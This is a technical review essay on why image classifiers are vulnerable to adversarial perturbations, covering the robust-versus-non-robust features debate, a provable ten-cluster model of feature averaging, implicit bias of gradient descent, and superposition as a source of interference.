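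A network trained on the randomly labelled set may also have learned from weak traces of robust features. An attack towards "frog" may make a photograph very slightly greener, and a network can learn from that trace when nothing else predicts the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set, but only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the set with the fixed rule. This leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3% and, as far as Goh's test can detect, none of the 43.7%. The fixed rule also excludes Goh's mixtures of robust and useless directions, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label.

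The result itself is solid. Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each reproduced the mislabelled-data experiment with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a set of invited comments in the journal Distill.

It may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with the fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from them, the more often adversarial examples from the original network also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. We would expect this if separately trained networks pick up the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data.

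It is less clear what the new network learned from. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, pointed out that the wrong labels come from a trained network and so carry information about it. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, then collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, along with its wrong labels. A fresh network trained only on these errors, with no perturbations, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label photographs of clothing as digits. A second network trained on those labeled photographs classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy. Learning from a network's mistakes is thus a general effect, a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

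Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the distillation explanation is equivalent to their own, because the new network could not have become accurate on real photographs unless the features it learned from the old one were useful there. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the fragility comes from patterns in the photographs or from how a network represents them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) traces adversarial examples to superposition instead.

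### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran's comment in the same discussion contains the most telling counterexample. Ordinary projected gradient descent tends to add a little of the target class to the image. To avoid this, he attacked one network, f, while protecting ten others of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, which he had trained from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack lowers

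loss(f, wrong label) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, correct label).

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack made its target network output the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. On a newly trained network it succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-data experiment under the fixed rule. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of real test images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label. The network had learned from the visible content of the training images, as a person would, and not from the perturbations.

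Nakkiran's figures for the ordinary attack also complicate the original claim. Engstrom and colleagues cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with the L-infinity budget, the network was right on 23.7% of test images and gave the shifted label to 40.4%, so it learned more from the visible features. With an L2 budget of 2.5 the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so which features the network learns more from apparently depends on the attack.

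He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns in it. Every image is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but became vulnerable later as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong labels.

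Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing every bug would still leave a network vulnerable as long as it relies on useful, non-robust features. They said they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is the only cause. Their thesis is weaker than the title of the 2019 paper suggests, and much easier to defend.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each successful attack on one network, they showed the original and altered images to four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the four networks respond to the two images almost identically, the attack has exploited a quirk of its target, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. If the responses differ as much as they do for two real images from the two classes, the attack has changed a feature that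 the networks share. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with small perturbations exploited bugs, while most of those with perturbations above a certain size changed shared features.

Bugs of this kind are easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured images made by Nakkiran's method, the target network returned to the correct label for about 86% of them. Images from the ordinary attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and attackers needed changes of about 32/255 to manipulate the shared features. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes less compute than adversarial training, protected mainly against bugs. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights shift slightly.

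All this assumes that whatever five similar networks have in common comes from the data, but some of the "features" could come from their shared architecture and training method instead. The measurements still suggest that adversarial training does more than change which features a network learns.

### What the non-robust features consist of

If networks do learn non-robust features, these could be accidents of the dataset or fragments of things that people see. If they are accidents, a defence could drop them without losing anything a person would miss. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many of them are fragments, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The nose is part of a pattern that people recognise, but an attacker can imitate its texture with a small perturbation.

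To test this, they combined the two 2019 constructions. They trained networks on the mislabelled images, so that the networks would learn only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt with a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random labels scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, but leakage could explain that. Those trained under the fixed rule scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. On nine-class ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the fixed rule gave 21.8% to 24.4%. Springer and colleagues note that the fixed rule ties visible features to wrong labels and should push scores below chance, so even a small excess supports their hypothesis. However, if rebuilt images still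 contain non-robust features, as Crawford and colleagues found, the networks could score above chance without the link the hypothesis proposes. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather thin.

A related prediction by Springer and colleagues held up better. They expected robust features to be more similar across networks than non-robust ones, so adversarial examples made for a slightly robust network should transfer better to other networks. To test this, they trained source networks with various L2 budgets. Examples aimed at a particular wrong label largely failed to transfer from an ordinary network, but transferred far more often from a network trained with a budget of about 1/16.

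Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond classification with labels. They used the 2019 filtering method to make robust and non-robust versions of two datasets, then trained networks on them with three methods that need no labels. One method trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. They fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the original images.

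For CIFAR-10, the worst such ratio across these methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary training but 0.141 with noise removal. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. They had extracted both kinds of feature from classifiers, and the robust ones still carried over well, so the difference is real and not just a result of the extraction. Non-robust features are still useful for classification, because they help a classifier label photographs it has never seen.

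Non-robust features can also do harm when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. In other cases these features seem useful, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends that claim to medical scans.

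### Different features, or a different use of them?

The 2018 and 2019 accounts agree that attackers exploit patterns that make the network accurate on new photographs, so reducing overfitting would not remove the problem. Ilyas and colleagues cite the patterns that Jetley and colleagues found as further examples of non-robust features, because those patterns look meaningless to people and the network needs them for its accuracy.

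Jetley and colleagues want a network to keep responding to the same image directions, but more selectively. Ilyas and colleagues instead want to stop the network from learning non-robust features, by adversarial training or another way of building human preferences into training.

The two views are hard to separate by experiment because they count different things as features. If a network counted the diamond stripes towards "frog" only when the rest of the image fit, Jetley and colleagues would say it was using the stripes more insightfully, while Ilyas and colleagues would say it had swapped a non-robust feature for a more robust one. If Springer and colleagues are right about fragments, many improvements will fit both descriptions. The texture of a dog's nose is real evidence for a dog, and a network would do better to check it against the rest of the animal than to ignore it.

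The filtered training set comes closest to testing Jetley and colleagues' prediction that a network forced to ignore some directions would remain just as vulnerable along the ones it still uses. At the L2 budget of 0.25, the network trained on rebuilt images was clearly less vulnerable than an ordinary one, which counts against the prediction if it extends to features in the broader sense. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, about what the prediction implies. Nakkiran's black and white images show that the network can be the source of the vulnerability even when the data are not. The cause there is overfitting, whereas the directions found in 2018 work just as well on new photographs.

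Some attacks use features that anyone can see. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) describes one such method, called a copy/paste attack. The method first generates patches that push many kinds of images towards one chosen class. A person then looks for natural objects that resemble the patches and pastes a photograph of such an object into another image. The attack succeeds if the pasted object makes the network change its label, even though a person would still recognise the original subject.

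Pasting an object into an image changes it far more than the usual limits on perturbation size allow, so these attacks do little to explain why tiny perturbations work. But a feature that responds to a whole, visible object may well be robust to small perturbations. If so, a defence that removed only non-robust features would not stop these attacks. The network wrongly bases its label on an irrelevant object, which is a problem of feature use under any definition.

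For small perturbations, a more direct test would be a comparison with an adversarially trained network, which the 2018 work lacked. The result would favour Jetley and colleagues if the most curved directions stayed the same and the response curves along them changed, or Ilyas and colleagues if the network had come to rely on different directions. The 2026 measurements by Crawford and colleagues don't distinguish between these outcomes, because they separate features that several networks share from quirks of a single network, and both accounts are about the shared features.

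## A provable case in which using features separately gives robustness

Because nobody can list the features in a photograph, some theorists study invented data whose features they know. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for one such kind of data, ordinary training produces a network that is accurate but easy to attack, because the network merges features it could have kept apart. The paper also proves that the same training method, given finer labels, produces a network that keeps the features apart. That network is just as accurate and much more robust.

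### Ten clusters in two classes

The data are points in d dimensions, grouped around k centres μ₁, …, μₖ. Every centre has length √d, and any two centres are perpendicular. Each data point is a randomly chosen centre plus independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the network has to predict the class. The features here are the centres, so each feature is a direction in input space, as it was for Jetley and colleagues.

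This example uses d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and k = 10, with five clusters in each class, as Li and colleagues did in their simulations. Each cluster centre then has a length of 55.4. The noise is about as long, but it is spread over all 3,072 dimensions. Its component along any one centre is only about 1, so the calculations below ignore it.

Two centres are √(2d) ≈ 78.4 apart. A classifier that always chose the nearest centre could therefore withstand any change shorter than half that distance, √(d/2) ≈ 39.2.

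### The attack on an averaged feature

The networks in these proofs have a single layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network adds the outputs of half its neurons and subtracts those of the other half, and the sign of the total determines the predicted class.

Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, turns all the positive neurons towards the average of the positive centres, and all the negative neurons towards the average of the negative centres. Up to a constant factor, the trained network is

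f(x) = ReLU( (μ₁ + … + μ₅) · x ) − ReLU( (μ₆ + … + μ₁₀) · x ).

For a point at μ₁, the first term is μ₁ · μ₁ = d = 3,072 and the second is zero, because all the other products are zero. The network therefore gets the class right. Noise shifts the score by only a few per cent.

Now let an attacker subtract a fraction t of every positive centre and add the same fraction of every negative one:

ρ = −t (μ₁ + … + μ₅) + t (μ₆ + … + μ₁₀).

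The first term falls to d − 5td and the second rises to 5td. They are equal at t = 1/10, and any larger t gives the wrong class. ρ is the sum of ten perpendicular pieces, each of length t√d, so its length at t = 1/10 is √(10d)/10 = √(d/10), about 17.5. For k clusters in two equal classes, the attack succeeds when the length of ρ is just over √(d/k).

That is less than half of 39.2, and the gap widens as the number of clusters grows. With 100 clusters, a perturbation of length 5.5 is enough, while half the distance between two centres is still 39.2. The arithmetic is much the same as for the linear score of Goodfellow and colleagues. The perturbation is universal, meaning that the same one works on every point of a class.

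### One neuron per cluster

A more robust network gives each cluster its own neuron, with a threshold:

f(x) = sum over positive clusters of ReLU( μⱼ · x − d/2 ) − sum over negative clusters of ReLU( μⱼ · x − d/2 ).

For a point at μ₁, the first neuron outputs d/2 and the other nine are silent. The attack that brought the averaged network to a tie, with t = 1/10, lowers the first neuron's output from 0.5d to 0.4d. Its other nine pieces achieve nothing, because their neurons stay below the threshold. To get a score for the wrong class, the attacker has to silence the first neuron and activate a negative one. The cheapest way to do this is to move more than halfway from μ₁ to a negative centre, which takes 39.2. (A change of 27.7 is enough to silence the first neuron, but it leaves the score at zero.)

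Both networks respond to the same ten directions and label almost all clean data correctly, but they combine their responses differently. So on this data, Jetley and colleagues are right that a network can become more robust by using the same features differently, without losing accuracy. Their 2018 experiments had left that open. As we would expect from the response curves, adding a little of μ₆ to an input in the averaged network counts against the positive class about equally in every positive cluster, while in the separated network it has no effect unless the rest of the input is already close to μ₆.

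Li and colleagues also describe the result in the rival view's terms. The average of the positive centres is a useful, non-robust feature, and the network learns it even though more robust features exist. The proof therefore shows that accuracy doesn't require vulnerability for some data, but it doesn't settle which description is better. The result requires data with well-separated clusters, and for some other data, it has been proved that no use of features helps.

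### Why training prefers the average

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and a training method tends to reach some of them more than others. This tendency is called the method's implicit bias. Researchers have mostly regarded it as a good thing, because it helps explain why networks do well on new data.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it can also do harm. They relied on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such training classifies all the training points correctly, the direction of the weights approaches a solution of the conditions that any minimum of this problem must meet:

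minimise ½ ‖θ‖² such that yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where θ is the list of all the weights and yᵢ is +1 or −1. Training thus tends towards small weights that still give every training point a clear score on the correct side. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points, so we might expect this bias to make networks robust.

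With hidden neurons it can do the opposite, as a rough count for the ten clusters suggests. Suppose a neuron devoted to one centre, with a score of 1 there, adds one unit to ½ ‖θ‖². Five such neurons add 5. A single neuron pointing along the average of five centres has a cosine of 1/√5 with each of them, so it has to be √5 times as large to give the same score. It adds only 2.24 and serves all five clusters. Keeping the weights small therefore favours the single averaged neuron, and the thresholds of the separated network would increase its total further.

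Vardi and colleagues studied training points that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They proved that every network meeting the conditions is vulnerable at all of these points, and that one perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the network's classification of them all. Near-perpendicularity limits the number of training points to roughly the number of dimensions, but in their experiments the same perturbation also worked on almost all points in much larger datasets.

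*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed that limit by requiring only the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular. Its theorem covers new data as well as training data and holds for any number of neurons. The perturbation depends only on the centres and their classes, so an attacker can compute it without seeing the network, and it works on every network that meets the conditions. This is a provable case of both universal perturbations and transfer. The paper also compares the trained network with a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, both are accurate, but fooling the nearest-neighbour rule takes a change on the order of √d, much larger than the change that fools the network.

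These two theorems describe the limit of very long training, which gradient descent may approach extremely slowly. Li and colleagues instead followed the weights step by step from tiny random starting values. A training point changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron responds to it. If the point belongs to the neuron's own class, training adds a small multiple of the point to those weights, and the multiple is larger when the network classifies the point badly. After the first step, every positive neuron responds to every positive training point, and the two-class labels don't distinguish one positive cluster from another. If the network classifies one cluster worse than the others, training adds larger multiples of its points, so each positive neuron accumulates the five cluster centres in nearly equal amounts.

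The proof needs strong assumptions. The dimension must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean ten billion dimensions if the unstated constant were 1. In simulations with 3,072 dimensions, the averaging still appeared. It persisted when Li and colleagues raised the number of training points from 1,000 to 50,000, let the centres overlap slightly or gave them unequal lengths, but it depended on a small learning rate (the size of each training step) and small starting weights. Networks in practice usually start from larger weights, so it is unclear how much of their vulnerability comes from this mechanism. The theorem by Frei and colleagues holds for any starting weights from which training fits the data, but only in the long run.

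### Changing the neurons

If the implicit bias is the problem, changing the network might redirect it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a function that penalises a neuron for pointing away from its input. For an input of length 1, the neuron outputs

ReLU( w · x ) × cos(angle between w and x)^(p − 1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. With p = 3, a neuron along the average of five centres responds to each centre a fifth as strongly as it would with p = 1, because the cosine of the angle between the neuron and each centre is 1/√5.

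The earlier comparison now favours separate neurons. At p = 3, the total for an averaged neuron is 5√5, or about 11.2, while the total for five separate neurons is still 5. At p = 2 the two totals are equal. Early training also changes, because each input now pulls on a neuron in proportion to their cosine raised to the power p − 1. When p = 3, a neuron with a cosine of 0.6 to one centre and 0.3 to another is pulled four times as strongly towards the first, so small initial differences in alignment grow.

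Min and Vidal proved that the averaged classifier can be fooled by perturbations just larger than 1/√k of a centre's length, while the separated one, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations of up to nearly √2/2 of that length. In the ten-cluster example, these limits are 17.5 and 39.2, as before. They conjectured, with support from simulations and a partial proof, that training would find the first classifier when p = 1 and the second when p is at least 3. Too large a p would stall training, because nearly every response would shrink to zero. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title includes the claim that gradient flow "provably learns robust classifiers" for perpendicular clusters.

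Min and Vidal also trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to tell whether an MNIST digit is odd or even, so that each digit forms a natural cluster. Larger values of p made the networks more robust to a strong gradient attack with an L-infinity budget, and slightly more accurate on clean digits. But the neurons did not come to represent individual digits, so the theory cannot fully explain these results. Min and Vidal suspect that the gain comes from the hidden neurons' more varied responses to different images.

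### Changing the labels

Li and colleagues kept ReLU but changed the labels. They trained a network to predict which of the k clusters a point came from, then summed the softmax probabilities within each class to get a two-class answer. With these labels, only points from cluster 1 push up the neurons for cluster 1, and all other points push them down. They proved that gradient descent turns each neuron towards a single cluster centre, and that the two-class answers are almost always correct on clean data. The network also withstands changes on the order of √d, which is the best possible here up to a constant factor. In the noise-free example, the radius approaches 39.2 as the scores grow during training.

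The constants in the proofs are much looser than that. For ten clusters, the proofs guarantee that an attack of length 70 defeats the averaged network and that the separated network withstands changes of up to 5.5. These bounds don't establish that the separated network is more robust. With two equal classes, the proofs establish this only above 1,600 clusters. The formal result therefore describes what happens as the number of clusters grows, and the evidence for ten clusters comes from the noise-free calculation and the simulations.

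Finer labels don't force a network to separate its features. Li and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the output for each cluster uses its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class:

fⱼ(x) = ReLU( (μⱼ + sum of the centres in the class of j) · x ).

For a point at μ₁, output 1 is 2d, the outputs for the other four positive clusters are d, and the negative outputs are zero. The network so identifies the right cluster and has almost no loss on the finer labels, but it still relies heavily on the class average. In the noise-free example, a change of 27.7 is enough to make the network put a point in the wrong class. With 100 clusters, a change of 10.8 is enough, whereas a network that uses the centres separately would still withstand changes of up to 39.2.

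So the remedy depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent as well as on the cluster labels. Among the networks that fit these labels, gradient descent from small weights happens to find a robust one. A different training method could fit them equally well and produce the fragile network.

In Li and colleagues' simulations on the ten-cluster data with only two labels, adversarial training also partly separated the features. It turned neurons towards individual centres, though less cleanly than training with cluster labels did. It made the network much more robust than ordinary two-label training did, but slightly less robust than cluster labels did. It worked best with attacks of length 40, close to half the distance between two centres. Adversarial training therefore changes how the network combines the directions it responds to on this data, but it may not do so on photographs.

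### Two labels against ten on real images

To test the idea on real images, Li and colleagues merged MNIST's ten classes into odd and even digits, and CIFAR-10's ten classes into the first five and the last five. They trained one 18-layer network on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then converted the second network's outputs to two-class answers. The network trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under attack on both datasets, with both L2 and L-infinity budgets.

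They reported the size of the gain only as curves, and they used standard projected gradient descent without the other attacks in AutoAttack. A stronger attack might lower both curves, possibly by different amounts.

The conversion to two classes may have made the network with ten labels less robust in these tests. Li and colleagues added up its raw scores for each group of five classes, whereas the theorem uses the sum of its probabilities. In the noise-free ten-cluster example, adding up raw scores would reduce the radius from 39.2 to 22.6, because an attacker could again benefit from pushing the input a little towards all five wrong clusters at once. Separate features might therefore help more than these tests suggest.

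Even so, the network with ten labels is far from robust in the usual sense. Training on ten labels is the ordinary way to train on CIFAR-10, and a network trained that way kept almost no accuracy under attack in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. Merging the classes makes the task somewhat easier to defend, since mistaking a cat for a bird no longer counts as an error, but it doesn't change the network.

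Li and colleagues also looked for feature averaging inside a network. They took an 18-layer network already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only that part. They used the average activations for each class, which are directions in activation space, as the features. With two labels, the weights lined up about equally with all five classes in their group, whereas with ten labels each set of weights lined up mainly with its own class. This is good evidence that the last layers of a real network average features when the labels are coarse. It is weaker evidence about the layers between the pixels and those features, where an attacker's small changes to the pixels first take effect.

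Ten labels may still be too coarse. "Dog" covers many breeds, poses and body parts, and a network could average over those as it does over clusters. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine many local, meaningful features into a single fragile one, and they point to training with labelled parts as a practical remedy. The conjecture is plausible but hard to refute, since anyone can say that a vulnerable network's labels were not fine enough. ImageNet's labels distinguish many breeds of dog, yet universal perturbations still work on networks trained with them.

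In this model, averaging can explain only a limited loss of robustness. Separating the features lengthens the shortest attack by a factor of √(k/2), where k is the number of clusters, which is only 2.2 for ten clusters. In 3,072 dimensions there are at most 3,072 perpendicular centres, so the factor cannot exceed about 39, even without noise. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular, so changing one feature can affect others even when each has its own direction.

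## Features packed into too few dimensions

The ten-cluster network was vulnerable because training merged features that it had room to keep apart. A layer in superposition lacks that room because it represents more features (here, directions in activation space) than it has dimensions. Part of a network's vulnerability could therefore come from representing many features with a limited number of units.

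### How overlap becomes interference

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition by training tiny networks on invented data, where they could see every feature. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature, many of them zero. The network compresses the list x into a shorter one, h = Wx, and is trained to restore x with ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them like the corners of a pentagon.

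Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, so that the layer's activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … To read feature j, the next layer multiplies h by vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + sum over all other i of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the feature's own strength. The second is interference, the sum of the other features' strengths weighted by their overlap with feature j. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the other pairs by −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two features, although all four have a true strength of zero. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. This works as long as few features are active together, as is normal for sparse data.

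An attacker can create the abnormal case on purpose. Take 100 features in 20 dimensions. Their overlaps cannot all be smaller than about 0.2, so suppose that every pair overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2. One active feature then shifts the reading of feature j by 0.2, and a threshold of 0.5 hides the error. Now let the attacker move each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. The reading rises by

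99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99.

Feature j now looks fully present, even though the attacker did not change it. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically shift the reading by about 0.1.

The arithmetic of aligned changes from Goodfellow and colleagues applies here too, and superposition explains where the small weights come from. Without superposition, the weights linking the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), but with it they look like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …). The ε entries are there only because the layer has fewer dimensions than features. More data would not remove them, since the network that best fits unlimited sparse data still uses superposition.

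Elhage and colleagues tested this with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. Gradient descent worked poorly as an attack on very sparse data, because the ReLUs were inactive 99% of the time and gave no gradient, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The example suggests why, since the best attack on a feature follows its row of weights. That row's squared length is 1 + 99 × 0.2², or about 5, which is also the number of features per dimension. The squared error from an attack of fixed length should therefore grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

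They were reluctant to extend the result to real networks, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition at all.

### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended the idea by training 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, each on data of a different sparsity. Sparser data produced more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the weights.

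The one clear exception with gradient attacks was that vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. If the pairing is perfect, each feature overlaps with only one other, by −1, and the ReLU removes that interference completely. Vulnerability evidently depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

They then ran the experiment in reverse, training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. The robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

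These are decent causal experiments, with two weaknesses. The first experiment could change superposition only by changing the sparsity of the data, so the networks also faced different test inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to have hidden part of the effect, not to have produced it. Their main attack also took only one gradient step, and ReLUs are known to hide gradients in this setting. They added noise to the inputs to get around this, but a stronger attack might still narrow the gap between the robust and the ordinary networks.

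### Attacks that the geometry predicts

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier. Unlike a toy network that reconstructs its input, it has classes and so can misclassify. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input x to h = Wₑx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and gives class c the score w_c · h. The class vectors w_c are the features.

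To turn class j into class k, an attacker needs to raise (w_k − w_j) · h. A change δ to the input raises it by

δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

which, for a given L2 length, is largest when δ points along Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). In the trained networks, the evidence for each class entered the layer along nearly the same direction that the network used to read that class out. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_k − w_j). If the class vectors are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except j and k, and the attacker can only succeed by really giving k more evidence than j. If they overlap, small changes to the evidence for unrelated classes help too.

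Projected gradient descent found almost exactly these attacks. The cosine between its perturbations and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. But a gradient attack should follow the predicted direction whether or not any features overlap, because the network is linear and that direction is just the gradient of the difference between two scores. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

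Changing the number of dimensions is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class vectors became perpendicular, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 fell steeply as the layer became more crowded:

| Size of the layer | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
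| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100%, presumably because this measure also counts attacks that change the true label. More classes also make the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole drop, because ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% while eight classes in two dimensions kept 11.1%.

The geometry also explains why attacks transfer in this setting. Rotating all the directions in a layer together preserves their overlaps, and therefore the best attack, while rearranging them relative to one another changes both. If classes 1 and 2 are at right angles and a third class points halfway between them, the attack from 1 to 2 does not change the evidence for the third class. If the third class instead points along class 1 and away from class 2, the same attack sharply lowers its evidence.

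Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by changing the data. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks trained from different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When evidence came in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When the classes were correlated in a ring, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and transfer reached 98%. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to fragile patterns that many networks learn from similar data. Here the networks share an arrangement of features that also comes from the data, but no single feature has to be fragile.

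### Evidence from real networks

Researchers estimate a real network's features with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary, which contains more directions than the layer has dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with various L2 budgets. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training changes much else about a network, and simpler activations might be easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition.

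They also counted active features in 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 on average and an image attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351. That fits an attack that nudges many features at once. However, the one-step attack raised the count only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also respond strangely to attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues checked for this problem in a different network, CLIP. They replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and between 89% and 99% of the attacked images still fooled the network. The autoencoders therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work, though this doesn't prove that each dictionary entry is a real feature.

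Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in ResNet18 itself, so their evidence from the real network covers only how robustness affects superposition. A defender needs to know how superposition affects robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled this packing by inserting a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and process the patches together. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". To test whether overlaps predict such side effects, they compared how much each attack changed each class score with how much that class's vector overlapped with the difference between the target and source vectors. They excluded the source and target classes, which would match automatically. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the correlation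 was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

Some of this follows from the design. With only two dimensions, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so an attack that moves those numbers from "truck" towards "car" must change the other eight scores in a fixed pattern. But the effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer actually used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. As in the ten-cluster theorems, a preference for small weights can push a network towards sharing directions.

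The robust accuracies don't fit the theory well. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the usual attack budget, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1) in the same runs, so the share of correctly labelled images that were still labelled correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues present the small change in robust accuracy as evidence against a simpler explanation, that narrow networks are fragile because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy photographs tracked clean accuracy, as would be expected if capacity were the cause, but robust accuracy did not.

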